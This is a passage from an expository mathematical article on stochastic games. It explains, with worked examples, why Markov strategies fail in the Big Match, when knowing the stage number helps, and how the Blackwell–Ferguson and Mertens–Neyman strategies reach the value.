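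This amounts to choosing one of n+1 plans with equal probability, namely stopping at stage 1, at stage 2, and so on up to stage n, or not at all. It guarantees 1/2 per stage because the plans' payoffs add up to the same total whatever player 2 does. If player 2 picks 0 at stage s, the n−s+1 plans that are still continuing each earn 1 at that stage. If he picks 1, the plan that stops at stage s earns 1 at each of the n−s+1 stages from s to n. Either way, stage s adds n−s+1 to the total. The total over all stages is n(n+1)/2, so the average plan earns n/2, or 1/2 per stage.

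The argument works only if the game has a last stage. Without one, player 1 would have to spread his chance of stopping evenly over infinitely many stages, which is impossible. Any schedule he fixes in advance puts nearly all of that chance on some finite number of early stages.

### No Markov strategy guarantees anything

Player 2 can exploit this against every Markov strategy. Such a strategy is a list x₁, x₂, x₃, … of stopping probabilities, one for each stage. Player 1 stops at stage t with overall probability

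pₜ = (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−xₜ₋₁)·xₜ.

Player 2 cannot influence the probability pₙ that player 1 stops at stage n, because player 1 ignores player 2's choices. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that player 1 stops after stage N, which is pN₊₁ + pN₊₂ + …, goes to 0 as N grows.

For any ε above 0, player 2 can therefore choose N so large that this chance is at most ε. He picks 0 up to stage N and 1 at every later stage. Flesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

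- Player 1 stops by stage N. Player 2 has picked 0 at that stage, so player 1 earns 0 for ever.
- Player 1 never stops. He earns 1 for N stages and 0 at every later stage, so his long-run average is 0.
- Player 1 stops after stage N and earns 1 for ever. This has probability at most ε.

Player 1's expected long-run average is thus at most ε. Since player 2 can do this for every ε, the Markov strategy guarantees only 0. It does no better in long finite games, because the same reply keeps player 1's average over n stages to at most ε + N/n.

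As an example, suppose player 1 stops at stage t with probability 1/(t+1)², so with probability 1/4 at the first stage, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The probability that he is still continuing after stage N is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)…(1 − 1/(N+1)²) = (N+2)/(2(N+1)).

The probability that player 1 is still continuing falls towards 1/2, so with probability 1/2 he never stops. If he is still continuing after stage N, the chance that he will ever stop is 1/(N+2). After 98 stages this chance is 1 percent, and player 2 can safely switch from 0 to 1. By then player 1 has stopped and lost with probability 49.5 percent, and the probability that he stops later and wins is about 0.5 percent. His expected long-run average is about 0.005, and even over 10,000 stages he averages only about 0.01.

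Player 1 could instead lower his probabilities more slowly, stopping at stage t with probability 1/(t+1). The probability that he is still continuing after stage N is 1/(N+1), which goes to 0, so he is certain to stop eventually. Player 2 doesn't need to switch against this schedule, because picking 0 at every stage leaves player 1 with 0.

In both cases player 2 waits. Player 1's total probability of stopping is at most 1, and because his schedule is fixed in advance, that probability accumulates at the same rate whatever player 2 does. While player 2 waits, player 1's payoff is 1 at every stage, but this does not affect the long-run average because the waiting lasts only finitely many stages or ends when player 1 stops.

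### An opponent who cannot switch

Restricting player 2 to stationary strategies shows why waiting matters. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) study this restriction in *Playing against a stationary opponent* because of its link to decision problems with unknown but fixed transition probabilities. In the Big Match, player 1 can then toss a fair coin at the first stage to decide whether to stop, and continue for ever if he doesn't. If player 2 picks 1 with a fixed probability y, player 1 expects y per stage if he stops and 1−y if he continues, so his expected payoff is 1/2 overall for every y. An unrestricted player 2 defeats this strategy by picking 0 at the first stage and 1 from then on.

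Markov strategies can fail even against stationary opponents. Grand-Clément and Vieille add a third action for player 2, which we call passing. Passing pays 1/2 to player 1, and the game continues even if player 1 tries to stop. The discounted value is still 1/2, but an attempt to stop may now have no effect, so it matters how many attempts player 1 makes.

If player 1 ignores player 2's choices, then to secure 1/2 against every stationary opponent for all small λ, he must make 0, 1, 2, 3, … attempts in an endless play with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The number of attempts then has mean 1 and variance 2. In a Markov strategy, however, attempts at different stages are independent, so the variance of their number cannot exceed its mean. No Markov strategy therefore produces this distribution, and Grand-Clément and Vieille show that none comes arbitrarily close to it.

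Player 1 can easily produce the right distribution with two memory states. He tosses a fair coin before each stage, tries to stop as long as it lands heads, and continues for ever after the first tails. He needs to remember only whether tails has come up, and he still never reacts to player 2. In the original Big Match this strategy is worthless against an unrestricted opponent, who can pick 0 until the coin has almost certainly landed tails and 1 afterwards.

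### Why the past matters although past payoffs are sunk

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy shows that memory helps player 1 in the Big Match, even though past payoffs have no effect on the long-run average and, until he stops, the game ahead of him is the same as at the start. These two facts seem to imply that he can ignore the past and that a Markov strategy is good enough. Since every Markov strategy is worthless, one might then wrongly conclude, as Hansen and colleagues point out, that every strategy is worthless.

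Player 1 cannot change past payoffs, and he can forget the past once without loss. Suppose he has a strategy that guarantees 0.49. If he continues for 1,000 stages without looking at player 2's choices and only then starts the strategy, he is still guaranteed 0.49. But if he forgets the past at every stage, he restarts the strategy each time and never gets beyond its first step. He then stops with the same probability at every stage, and this stationary strategy guarantees only 0.

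Under discounting, a player can start afresh at every stage without harm, as Shapley's theorem shows. Under the long-run average payoff, no single stage has any weight, so player 1 can put off the useful part of a plan forever without any single delay lowering his payoff.

*Simplifying Optimal Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1998) gives a theorem on exactly when a player can ignore the past. It uses the idea of a non-improving strategy, which is one that, after any history, guarantees no more than it would if play started in the current state. All stationary strategies are non-improving because their play in each state doesn't depend on the history.

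Strategies that do improve are easy to find. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, in *Improving strategies in stochastic games*, give an example with a single player who at each stage either takes 1 and stays, or takes 0 and then receives 0 forever. If he uses a fair coin toss to choose at the first stage and always takes 1 afterwards, his strategy guarantees 1/2 at the start, and 1 once he has survived the first stage.

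For every non-improving strategy and every ε above 0, the theorem gives a stationary strategy that guarantees at least as much up to ε. In the Big Match stationary strategies guarantee 0, so non-improving strategies do too. Every strategy with a positive guarantee must therefore guarantee more after some histories than it did at the start. An optimal strategy can't do this, because it already guarantees the value, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. So player 1 has no optimal strategy in the Big Match, even with unlimited memory.

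In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, player 1 lowers his probability of stopping each time he continues against a 0, so player 2 can no longer use up the chance of stopping by picking 0 and waiting. Player 1 has to keep track of player 2's choices to do this, and a finite memory without a clock is not enough.

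## When does knowing the stage number help?

Knowing the stage number doesn't help player 1 in the Big Match, because Markov strategies guarantee him no more than stationary ones. In other games it lets him guarantee the value exactly when stationary strategies only get arbitrarily close, or get arbitrarily close when stationary strategies can't. In 2002, Flesch and colleagues worked out which combinations of these cases can occur in finite games with the long-run average payoff.

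Write S for stationary strategies, M for Markov strategies and H for strategies that may use the whole history. Add 0 if the player has an optimal strategy of that kind, and ε if he has an ε-optimal one for every ε above 0. A strategy only counts if it is good from every starting state. Then

S0 ⇒ M0 ⇔ H0 ⇒ Sε ⇒ Mε ⇒ Hε,

and none of the one-way arrows can be reversed.

| Arrow | In words | Game where the converse fails |
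|---|---|---|
| S0 ⇒ M0 | An optimal stationary strategy is also an optimal Markov strategy | The two-state game of the first section |
| M0 ⇔ H0 | If any strategy is optimal, some Markov strategy is | None |
| H0 ⇒ Sε | If any strategy is optimal, stationary strategies come as close to the value as the player likes | The hide-or-run game |
| Sε ⇒ Mε | Near-optimal stationary strategies are also Markov strategies | The shuttle game below |
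| Mε ⇒ Hε | Near-optimal Markov strategies are a special case of history-dependent ones | The Big Match |

The last condition, Hε, always holds by the theorem of Mertens and Neyman. The strongest condition in the chain that holds can differ between the two players. In the Big Match, for example, player 2 has an optimal stationary strategy, while player 1 satisfies only Hε.

A clock helps in two kinds of games. Some games satisfy M0 but not S0, so a player needs a clock to secure the value exactly. Others satisfy Mε but not Sε, so a player without a clock or memory cannot get arbitrarily close to the value.

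### Reaching the value exactly

In the two-state game, player 1 needs Top to deter player 2 from playing Right, but Top hurts him when player 2 plays Left. No fixed probability of Top therefore guarantees him the value of 1. If he knows the stage number, he can play Top less and less often while always keeping its probability positive. Flesch and colleagues give an optimal strategy of this kind, in which he plays Top with probability 1/n at stage n.

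To see why, let aₙ be the probability that play is still in state 1 at stage n and player 2 chooses Right there. Play moves to state 2 at stage n with probability aₙ/n. These probabilities add up to at most 1, since play can move only once. By Kronecker's lemma, a standard fact about series, the average of a₁, …, aₙ therefore tends to 0. So player 2 can play Right at only a vanishing share of the stages before play moves to state 2. Against Left, player 1 loses 1/n on average at stage n, and the average of these losses also tends to 0. His expected average payoff thus tends to 1, whatever player 2 does.

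How long this takes depends on player 2. In a game of N stages, player 2 can play Left for the first 1/e of the stages (about 37 percent) and Right from then on. The threat is so weak by then that player 1 averages only about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, however large N is. The strategy is therefore optimal for the long-run average but not uniformly optimal.

Player 1 can fix this by lowering the probability of Top more slowly, to 1/√n at stage n. The same reasoning then shows that over N stages he loses at most √N to Right and 2√N to Left. His average payoff is therefore at least 1 − 3/√N against every opponent, or 0.97 for N = 10,000. Flesch and colleagues note that the whole chain also holds for uniform optimality.

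### What the existence of an optimal strategy implies

The surprising arrow is H0 ⇒ Sε. If an optimal strategy exists, even one that depends on the past in complicated ways, then for every ε > 0 there is a stationary strategy within ε of optimal. Flesch and colleagues proved this in 1998, and also showed that an optimal Markov strategy exists in that case. Their construction uses only the fact that an optimal strategy exists, not its form.

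The proof tracks the value v(z) of the current state z as play proceeds. A mixed action of player 1 is locally optimal if the expected value of the next state is at least v(z) whatever player 2 does. Player 1 has such an action in every state. An action of player 2 is neutral if it keeps the expected value at exactly v(z) against all of player 1's locally optimal actions. In the restricted game, player 1 may use only locally optimal actions and player 2 only neutral ones.

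For example, if we raise the payoff in state 2 of the two-state game from 1 to 2, the value from state 1 is still 1, because player 2 can always play Left. All of player 1's actions are locally optimal. Right is not neutral, because Top against Right moves play to a state worth 2. Player 2 may therefore play only Left in the restricted game.

While player 2 uses only neutral actions, an optimal strategy of player 1 must use only locally optimal ones. Otherwise player 2 could at some point lower the expected value by a fixed amount and play near-optimally from then on, leaving player 1 with less than the value. An optimal strategy therefore also guarantees the value in the restricted game, and the discounted values of the restricted game approach a limit of at least v as λ goes to 0.

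Player 1 now plays a stationary strategy that is optimal in the restricted game for some small λ. Locally optimal actions never let the value fall on average, and play keeps returning to every state of an ergodic class, so all states in the class have the same value. By the averaging argument from the section on discounting, player 1 earns nearly this value in the class as long as player 2 uses only neutral actions.

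In the real game player 2 can also play actions that are not neutral, so player 1 mixes in, with a small probability, every action that some locally optimal mixed action uses. The expected value then rises whenever player 2 plays a non-neutral action. Because the value is constant within an ergodic class, player 2 uses only neutral actions once play has settled in one. The value also does not fall on average before play reaches the class, so player 1's strategy is ε-optimal.

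In the example, player 1's best strategy in the restricted game is to play Bottom at every stage, since player 2 can only play Left. Mixing in Top with a small probability deters player 2 from playing Right.

Player 1 gets an optimal Markov strategy by playing these stationary strategies one after another with smaller and smaller ε, each for a long enough block of stages. He uses only locally optimal actions, so the expected value at the start of each block is at least what it was at the start of the game. Flesch and colleagues show that single-stage blocks are enough in the example, with ε = 1/n at stage n, which gives the strategy above.

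Another construction plays an optimal strategy for the one-stage game, then one for the two-stage game, then one for the three-stage game, and so on. In the original two-state game, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 at stage 1, with probabilities 2/5 and 1/2 at stages 2 and 3, and with probabilities of about 0.34, 2/5 and 1/2 at stages 4 to 6. The full strategy is uniformly optimal and remains optimal after every history.

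Player 1 has an optimal strategy exactly when the discounted values of the restricted game tend to at least v(z) in every state z. In the Big Match, stopping with any positive probability lets the expected value fall below 1/2 if player 2 picks 0, so player 1's only locally optimal action is to continue with certainty. Every action of player 2 is then neutral, so he can always pick 1. The restricted game therefore has value 0, which is less than 1/2, and this again proves that player 1 has no optimal strategy.

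### Some limits of the theorem

The theorem requires a strategy that is optimal from every starting state. Flesch and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can stay in state 1 and receive 1/4 per stage, or leave and move with equal probability to a Big Match or to a state where the payoff is always 0. Staying is optimal in state 1, but he has no optimal strategy in the Big Match. In such games he has a near-optimal strategy that is stationary as long as play remains in the states from which he can play optimally. If player 2 replies as well as he can, play never leaves those states. Every finite game has at least one state from which player 1 can play optimally.

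The definition of the long-run average also matters. Flesch and colleagues use the limit inferior of the expected average, which is less strict than the expected limit inferior of the average. The two criteria agree for stationary strategies. Flesch and colleagues point out that, under the stricter criterion, it is not clear that a player with an optimal strategy always has an optimal Markov strategy.

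Under other scoring rules, a player may not need to know the stage number. *Simplifying optimal strategies in limsup and liminf stochastic games* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth, 2018) considers games in which player 1 receives the limit superior of the stage payoffs themselves, which is the highest payoff that keeps recurring. Under this rule, a player who has an optimal strategy always has an optimal stationary one. In the two-state game, for example, player 1 can play Top with probability 1/2 at every stage. Either he plays Bottom against Left infinitely often, and so receives 1 infinitely often, or play moves to state 2. His mistakes don't lower his payoff, so he has no reason to make them rarer over time.

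The result is weaker if player 1 instead receives the limit inferior of the stage payoffs. In that case, if he has a strategy that stays optimal after every history, he also has one that depends on the past only through the previous state and actions.

### Approaching a value that stationary strategies miss

For a long time, stationary and Markov strategies gave the same guarantees in every known class of games. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found the first exception in *Markov strategies are better than stationary strategies* (1999). Play in their game can go back and forth between two states, so we can call it the shuttle game:

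| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, stay in state 1 | 0, stay in state 1 |
| State 1, Bottom | 0, move to state 2 | 1 for ever |
| State 2, Top | 0, move to state 1 | 0, stay in state 2 |
| State 2, Bottom | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |

The results hold for any payoff from 0 to 1 on a move between the states. In state 1, player 1 wants to play Top against Left. In both states he threatens Bottom to deter Right, but in state 2 Bottom ruins him if player 2 plays Left.

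Every stationary strategy guarantees player 1 only 0. In any state where he always plays Top, player 2 replies with Right, and play stays there with a payoff of 0. In any state where he sometimes plays Bottom, player 2 replies with Left. Play then continues until it reaches a state where he always plays Top, or until he plays Bottom against Left in state 2, which gives him 0 for ever. If he plays Bottom with probability 0.01 in both states, for example, play reaches state 2 about every 100 stages, and one visit in 100 ends with Bottom against Left. He earns nearly 1 per stage for about 10,000 stages on average, and 0 from then on.

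With a clock, he can guarantee almost 1. The Markov strategy of Flesch and colleagues has a parameter K and uses the same probabilities in both states. At stage n, player 1 plays Bottom with probability

1 − (n/(n+1))^(1/K),

which is never more than 1/(Kn) and is close to it for large n. With K = 10, the probability is about 0.067 at stage 1, 0.0095 at stage 10 and 0.001 at stage 100.

Suppose play starts in state 1. Player 1 can be ruined only if he plays Bottom twice, once in state 1 to get to state 2 and again in state 2 against Left. He plays Bottom at stage m with probability at most 1/(Km). Player 2 then gets a single chance in state 2, because if he plays Left and player 1 plays Top, play returns to state 1. This chance comes at stage m+1 or later, when player 1 plays Bottom with probability at most 1/(K(m+1)). Over all stages, the probability of ruin is therefore at most

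(1/K²)·(1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …) = 1/K².

With K = 10 this is 1 percent.

Player 2 can also play Right to hold player 1 to 0 at those stages. The argument with Kronecker's lemma applies again because player 1 plays Bottom with probability about 1/(Kn), so player 2 can play Right only at a vanishing share of stages before player 1 gets 1 forever. Visits to state 2 also become so rare that they don't affect the average. So player 1 guarantees at least 1 − 1/K² from state 1. If play starts in state 2, player 2 has one extra chance at the beginning, which lowers this guarantee by at most 1/K.

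The probability qₙ of playing Bottom at stage n has to fall at the right speed. The threat against Right works only if the sum of the qₙ is infinite, since otherwise player 2 could play Right forever with a good chance of never meeting Bottom. The risk of ruin stays small only if the sum of the squares qₙ² is small, because ruin takes two Bottoms. A constant probability makes both sums infinite, while 1/(Kn) makes the first infinite and the second small.

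In the Big Match, a single stop against a 0 gives player 1 the worst payoff forever, so the sum of the qₙ themselves would have to be both small and infinite.

The last section's theorem on non-improving strategies also gives, for each such strategy, a Markov strategy that guarantees at least as much, with no loss of ε. The proof is much the same as for optimal strategies, with the strategy's guarantee in place of the value. Stationary strategies guarantee 0 in the shuttle game, so every strategy with a positive guarantee must be improving, as in the Big Match. The Markov strategy above improves with time, since the remaining risk of ruin when play is in state 1 at stage n is at most 1/(K²n).

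According to *Markov strategies are better than stationary strategies*, every finite game has at least one starting state from which knowing the stage number doesn't raise what player 1 can guarantee. In the shuttle game, these are the absorbing states.

### When the opponent is known to be stationary

Knowing the stage number might help more if player 1 knew that player 2 was restricted to a stationary strategy. In the original Big Match, a coin toss at the first stage is then enough. But Markov strategies are not enough in the last section's variant by Grand-Clément and Vieille, where player 2 can also pass, which gives a payoff of 1/2 and cancels any attempt to stop.

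The shortfall is small. Suppose player 1 tosses his coin at the first stage, and player 2 picks 1 half the time and passes otherwise. With probability 1/4, player 1 tries to stop and player 2 has picked 1, so player 1 receives 1 at every stage from then on. Otherwise player 1 continues for ever and gets 1/4 per stage on average. His expected payoff is 0.4375, while the value is 0.5.

He does better by spreading his attempts over many stages. If he tries to stop with probability 0.000737 at each of the first 1,000 stages and never afterwards, he secures about 0.478 against every stationary opponent. No Markov strategy secures noticeably more.

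The last section's coin-tossing strategy with two memory states secures the full 1/2. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that in a class of absorbing games that includes generalised versions of the Big Match, a strategy with two memory states, updated without regard to anyone's actions, can be ε-optimal against stationary opponents for all small λ at once.

This is not true of all absorbing games. In another example of theirs, a pass ends the game:

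| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 for ever | 0 for ever | 1/2 for ever |
| Continue | 0, play goes on | 1, play goes on | 1/2 for ever |

The value is still 1/2. Player 1 can now try to stop only once, because the game ends whatever player 2 does at that stage. Suppose he ignores player 2's choices, and let P be the probability that he ever tries. Against an opponent who always picks 1, he gets P. Against one who picks 0 but has a tiny chance of passing at each stage, he gets about (1−P)/2, because if he ever tries to stop, he almost certainly does so before the first pass and receives 0, and if he never tries, a pass eventually gives him 1/2. The smaller of the two amounts is largest at P = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. So every strategy that ignores player 2's choices, whether it uses a clock, a secret coin or both, falls short of the value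 by at least 1/6.

Player 1 can close the gap against a stationary opponent by continuing for 1,000 stages and counting player 2's choices. He then stops if he has seen more 1s than 0s, and otherwise continues for ever. He is likely to misjudge the opponent only if the two numbers are about equally likely, and then the mistake lowers his average only slightly. His expected long-run average is never more than 0.01 below 1/2. An opponent who can switch defeats this strategy by picking 1 for the first 1,000 stages and 0 at the next.

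## How does a strategy with memory reach the value?

If an opponent can switch, a player who counts the opponent's choices must keep counting throughout the game to do well. In Blackwell and Ferguson's 1968 strategy for the Big Match, player 1 keeps a running tally of player 2's choices and uses it to set his probability of stopping at every stage. Mertens and Neyman later applied the same principle to every finite game.

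### The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy

In the Big Match, player 1 wins a stage by continuing against a 0 or stopping against a 1, and the result when he stops is his payoff for ever. Let k be the number of stages he has won minus the number he has lost while continuing, which is the number of 0s minus the number of 1s that player 2 has picked. Player 1 fixes a whole number N and stops at each stage with probability

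1/(k+N)².

Each 0 that player 2 picks raises k and makes player 1 more cautious, while each 1 lowers k and makes him bolder. Renault explains that if player 2 has picked many 0s, player 1 is earning well and has little reason to risk stopping. If player 2 has picked many 1s, player 1 is earning badly, but player 2 is taking a large risk, because he loses 1 at every later stage if player 1 stops against a 1. When k falls to −(N−1), player 1 stops with certainty, so k never goes lower.

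Suppose N = 3, and player 2 tries to wait player 1 out by picking 0 twice and 1 from then on:

| Stage | k before the stage | Probability of stopping | Player 2 picks | Probability that player 1 is still continuing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/25 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 6 | −1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.500 |
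| 7 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With probability 1/6, Player 1 stops at one of the first two stages and gets 0 forever. Otherwise he stops against a 1 by stage 7 and gets 1 forever.

Waiting longer doesn't help player 2. If he picks 0 at every stage, the probability that player 1 never stops is

(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/25)… = 2/3,

and in general it is 1 − 1/N. Against a Markov strategy, player 2 can use up nearly all of player 1's chance of stopping while he waits. Here, endless waiting uses up only 1/N of it, and player 1 earns 1 at every stage in the meantime. When player 2 finally switches to 1, the probability of stopping climbs again. After K zeros, player 1 is certain to stop by the (K+N)th 1 in a row.

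### Why the strategy guarantees almost one half

Write c for k+N, so that player 1 stops with probability 1/c², and give a position in which he is still continuing the worth

w(c) = (c−1)/(2c) = 1/2 − 1/(2c).

A position in which he has stopped is worth 0 or 1, the payoff he receives for ever. The expected worth never falls from one stage to the next, whatever player 2 picks:

- If player 2 picks 0, player 1 stops and gets 0 with probability 1/c², and otherwise c rises by 1. The expected worth is (1 − 1/c²)·w(c+1), which equals w(c).
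- If player 2 picks 1, player 1 stops and gets 1 with probability 1/c², and otherwise c falls by 1. The expected worth is 1/c² + (1 − 1/c²)·w(c−1), which also equals w(c).
- If c = 1, player 1 stops with certainty and gets 0 or 1, which is at least w(1) = 0.

The expected worth at every later stage is therefore at least its starting level, w(N) = (N−1)/(2N).

This has to be turned into a statement about payoffs. Since k never falls below −(N−1), the stages at which player 1 continues bring him at least half a point each, less (N−1)/2 in total. Continuing positions are worth less than 1/2, so his average over T stages falls short of the expected worth by at most (N−1)/(2T). He therefore averages at least

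(N−1)/(2N) − (N−1)/(2T)

in every game of T stages. In an endless play, either he stops and gets 0 or 1 for ever, or the lower limit of his average is at least 1/2, so his expected long-run average is at least (N−1)/(2N). With N = 50 this is 0.49, and over 10,000 stages he averages at least 0.487.

The sources index the strategy differently. Renault's version stops with probability 1/(k+M+1)², and he proves by induction on the stage that it guarantees M/(2(M+1)), which equals 1/2 − 1/(2N) when M = N−1. Flesch and colleagues use 1/(k+N)² and note that the strategy is ε-optimal once N is at least 1/(2ε), which agrees with this bound.

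The bound is exact, because player 1 wins with this probability if player 2 alternates between 0 and 1. With N = 3, in each pair that play reaches, player 1 stops against the 0 with probability 1/9 and against the 1 with probability 8/9 · 1/16 = 1/18. He is certain to stop eventually, and he is twice as likely to stop against a 0 as against a 1, so he wins with probability 1/3. With a larger N, the two stopping probabilities are closer together, so his probability of winning is closer to 1/2.

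The square in the formula also matters. If player 1 stopped with probability 1/(k+N) instead, he would be certain to stop eventually during a long run of 0s, and he would lose.

### All absorbing games

In the Big Match, player 1 alone decides when play ends, but in other absorbing games, such as the hide-or-run game, the ending can depend on both players' actions and on chance. Kohlberg (1974) proved in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States* that the n-stage values converge in every absorbing game. He also proved that the infinitely repeated game has a value equal to this limit if the players have the same information about past play. His near-optimal strategies extend the one for the Big Match.

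An absorbing game has only one state in which the players' choices matter, so player 1 can judge how he is doing by comparing his payoffs with the value of that state. With several such states, a high payoff now may come with a move to a worse state, so player 1 also has to take the next state into account.

### A score that sets the discount rate

The discounted Big Match suggests how to do this. Its optimal strategy is to stop with probability λ/(1+λ), which equals 1/(k+N)² when

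λ = 1/((k+N)² − 1).

The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy therefore amounts to playing optimally at each stage for a discount rate that falls when player 1 is winning and rises when he is losing. Every discounted finite game has optimal stationary strategies, so a player can apply this rule in any finite game if he has a suitable score for setting the discount rate.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses a small ε and a large number M, and starts with the score s₁ = M. At each stage t he does the following:

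1. He sets the discount rate to λₜ = 1/(sₜ·(ln sₜ)²).
2. He plays the mixed action that is optimal in the current state of the game with discount rate λₜ.
3. He sees his payoff rₜ and the next state zₜ₊₁, and updates the score to

sₜ₊₁ = max{ M, sₜ + rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁) + 2ε },

where v(zₜ₊₁) is the discounted value of the next state at the rate λₜ.

Apart from the small bonus 2ε, the score rises when the payoff is higher than the value of the state that play has reached, and falls when it is lower. A higher score means a lower discount rate, so player 1 is patient when he has been doing well and gives more weight to the present after a run of poor payoffs. He needs to observe only his payoffs and the states, not player 2's actions. In the 1982 version, Mertens and Neyman keep the discount rate fixed for a block of stages and update the score only when the block ends.

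In the Big Match, the discounted value is 1/2 for every discount factor. When player 1 continues, the score rises by 1/2 + 2ε if player 2 plays 0 and falls by 1/2 − 2ε if player 2 plays 1. Apart from the 2ε bonus, the score therefore changes by half as much as k.

In the two-state game of the first section, take M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. At the start, the discount rate is about 0.00002 and player 1 plays Top with probability 0.0046. As long as player 2 plays Left, the score rises by 0.02 per stage on average. After 100,000 stages it is about 3,000, and the probability of Top has fallen to 0.0023. If player 2 now switches to Right, player 1 earns 0 whenever he plays Bottom, and each such stage lowers the score by almost 1. The score would return to 1,000 after about 2,050 of these stages. Player 1 has a more than 99 percent chance of playing Top at least once before then, which moves play to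 state 2 for good.

### Why the expected value does not fall

Neyman (2003) explains in *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax* that a near-optimal strategy has to keep the value of the current state from falling on average and make the payoffs keep up with that value. Keeping the value from falling is not enough alone. In the Big Match, a player who always continues stays forever in a state with value 1/2 but may earn nothing.

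Optimal play for the rate λₜ ensures, by the Shapley equation, that the expected amount λₜ·rₜ + (1−λₜ)·v(zₜ₊₁) is at least v(zₜ), whatever player 2 does. Moving terms across gives

E[ v(zₜ₊₁) ] ≥ v(zₜ) − λₜ·E[ rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁) ].

So the value can fall on average only if the payoff is higher than the value of the next state, and then only by λₜ times the difference. The update adds this difference to the score, plus the bonus, so

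E[ v(zₜ₊₁) ] ≥ v(zₜ) − λₜ·E[ sₜ₊₁ − sₜ ] + 2ελₜ.

Each point added to the score may thus cost player 1 up to λₜ in value, and each point lost makes up for the same amount. As the score rises, further points become cheaper. Even if the score rises from M to infinity, the total cost is only the area under the curve λ(s) = 1/(s·(ln s)²) from M onwards, which is 1/ln M. The quantity

v(zₜ) − 1/ln sₜ

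therefore never falls on average, and the expected value of the current state stays within 1/ln M of where it started.

This calculation ignores two small errors. The discount rate changes slightly as the score moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the discounted values change with it. If M is large enough, each error is a small fraction of ελₜ, so the term 2ελₜ from the bonus covers both and leaves a surplus of at least ελₜ at every stage.

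### Why the payoffs keep up

Unless the score hits its floor M, the update rule can be read backwards as

rₜ = v(zₜ₊₁) + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − 2ε.

When we add this up over n stages, the changes in the score sum to sₙ₊₁ − s₁, which is never negative because the score starts at its floor. Player 1's average payoff is therefore at least the average of the values v(zₜ₊₁), minus 2ε and minus a correction for the stages at which the floor applied. Each of these stages lowers the bound on the total payoff by at most 1.

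The surplus limits the number of stages spent at the floor. The quantity v(zₜ) − 1/ln sₜ rises on average by at least ελₜ per stage, but it always lies between −1 and 1. The expected sum of the discount rates λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, … is therefore at most 2/ε. At the floor, the rate is the fixed number λ(M), so the expected number of stages spent there is at most 2/(ε·λ(M)), however long the game is. The loss from these stages, averaged over the whole game, tends to zero as the game gets longer.

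Player 1 therefore averages at least the value, minus a few ε, in every sufficiently long game. The same strategy gives the same guarantee for the limit inferior of the average. Since the discount rates have a finite sum with probability 1, they tend to 0 and the score tends to infinity, so player 1 becomes increasingly patient. Mertens and Neyman show that the values of the states visited also converge, and the average payoff then cannot stay far below them. Player 2 has a similar strategy that limits player 1's average payoff.

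### Choosing the discount rate for each score

The proof needs a function λ(s) that meets two conditions:

- It must fall fast enough for the area under the curve to be finite, since this area limits how much value player 1 can lose. The function 1/s falls too slowly.
- It must fall slowly enough that a change of a point or two in the score changes the discounted values by only a small fraction of λ(s).

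How slowly λ must fall as the score s grows depends on the game. In the Big Match the discounted value doesn't change with λ, and λ = 1/s² works. In the two-state game the discounted value is about 1 − √λ for small λ. With λ = 1/s² this is 1 − 1/s, which changes by about 1/s² when the score changes by one point. That change is as large as λ itself, so the bonus cannot offset it. With λ = 1/(s·(ln s)²), a one-point change at a score of 10,000 changes the discounted value by about 6 percent of λ, and this percentage falls to 0 as the score grows.

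Hansen and colleagues point out that 1/s raised to a power slightly above 1 can also be used, with the power depending on the game. The function 1/(s·(ln s)²) works for every finite game, but it makes M very large. M has to be about 22,000 to bring 1/ln M down to 0.1, and e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, to bring it down to 0.01. The bound doesn't cover games with fewer than M stages. In the Big Match, the area under 1/s² from M onwards is only 1/M, so M = 100 is enough to reach 0.01.

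### What the discounted value has to satisfy

A function λ(s) that meets both conditions exists only if the discounted value behaves well as λ goes to 0. Convergence to a limit is not enough for the proof, because the value could converge while moving up and down infinitely often, with movements that add up to infinity. Every such movement can cost player 1 something when his discount rate changes. Renault's version of the proof requires the change in the discounted value between two rates λ₁ and λ₂ to be at most

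∫ ψ(λ) dλ, taken from λ₁ to λ₂,

for some non-negative function ψ whose integral from 0 to 1 is finite.

This condition limits the total movement of the discounted value but allows it to change quickly near λ = 0. In the two-state game, the value changes at a rate of about 1/(2√λ), which grows without limit as λ goes to 0. The condition still holds because the integral of this rate from 0 to any λ is √λ, which is finite. Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that the discounted value of every finite game has an expansion in fractional powers of λ, so ψ can be a constant times λ to some power above −1. The proof uses the finiteness of the game only to obtain this condition.

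### How much the player has to remember

Both strategies use memory but no clock. For the Big Match, the memory state is the tally k. Hansen and colleagues count at most 2n−1 possible values up to stage n. Since the tally never falls below −(N−1), there are at most n+N−1, or about one new memory state per stage.

In the general strategy the memory state is the score s. It rises by at most 1 + 2ε per stage, but it can take many values because the discounted values are arbitrary real numbers. Player 1 can limit the number of values by choosing M as a multiple of ε and rounding each change in the score down to a multiple of ε. The rounding removes at most half of the bonus, and the proof still works with the other half if M is large enough. The score then has at most about n·(1+2ε)/ε possible values by stage n, so the number of memory states again grows in proportion to n. For ε = 0.01, this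 adds at most about 102 states per stage.

Both strategies update their memory deterministically, so the memory is public. This doesn't weaken the guarantees, because both proofs let player 2 choose his action at each stage knowing everything except player 1's next action. In a Big Match of a million stages with N = 50, player 1 needs up to 1,000,049 memory states, so 20 bits of memory are enough.

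## How little memory is enough?

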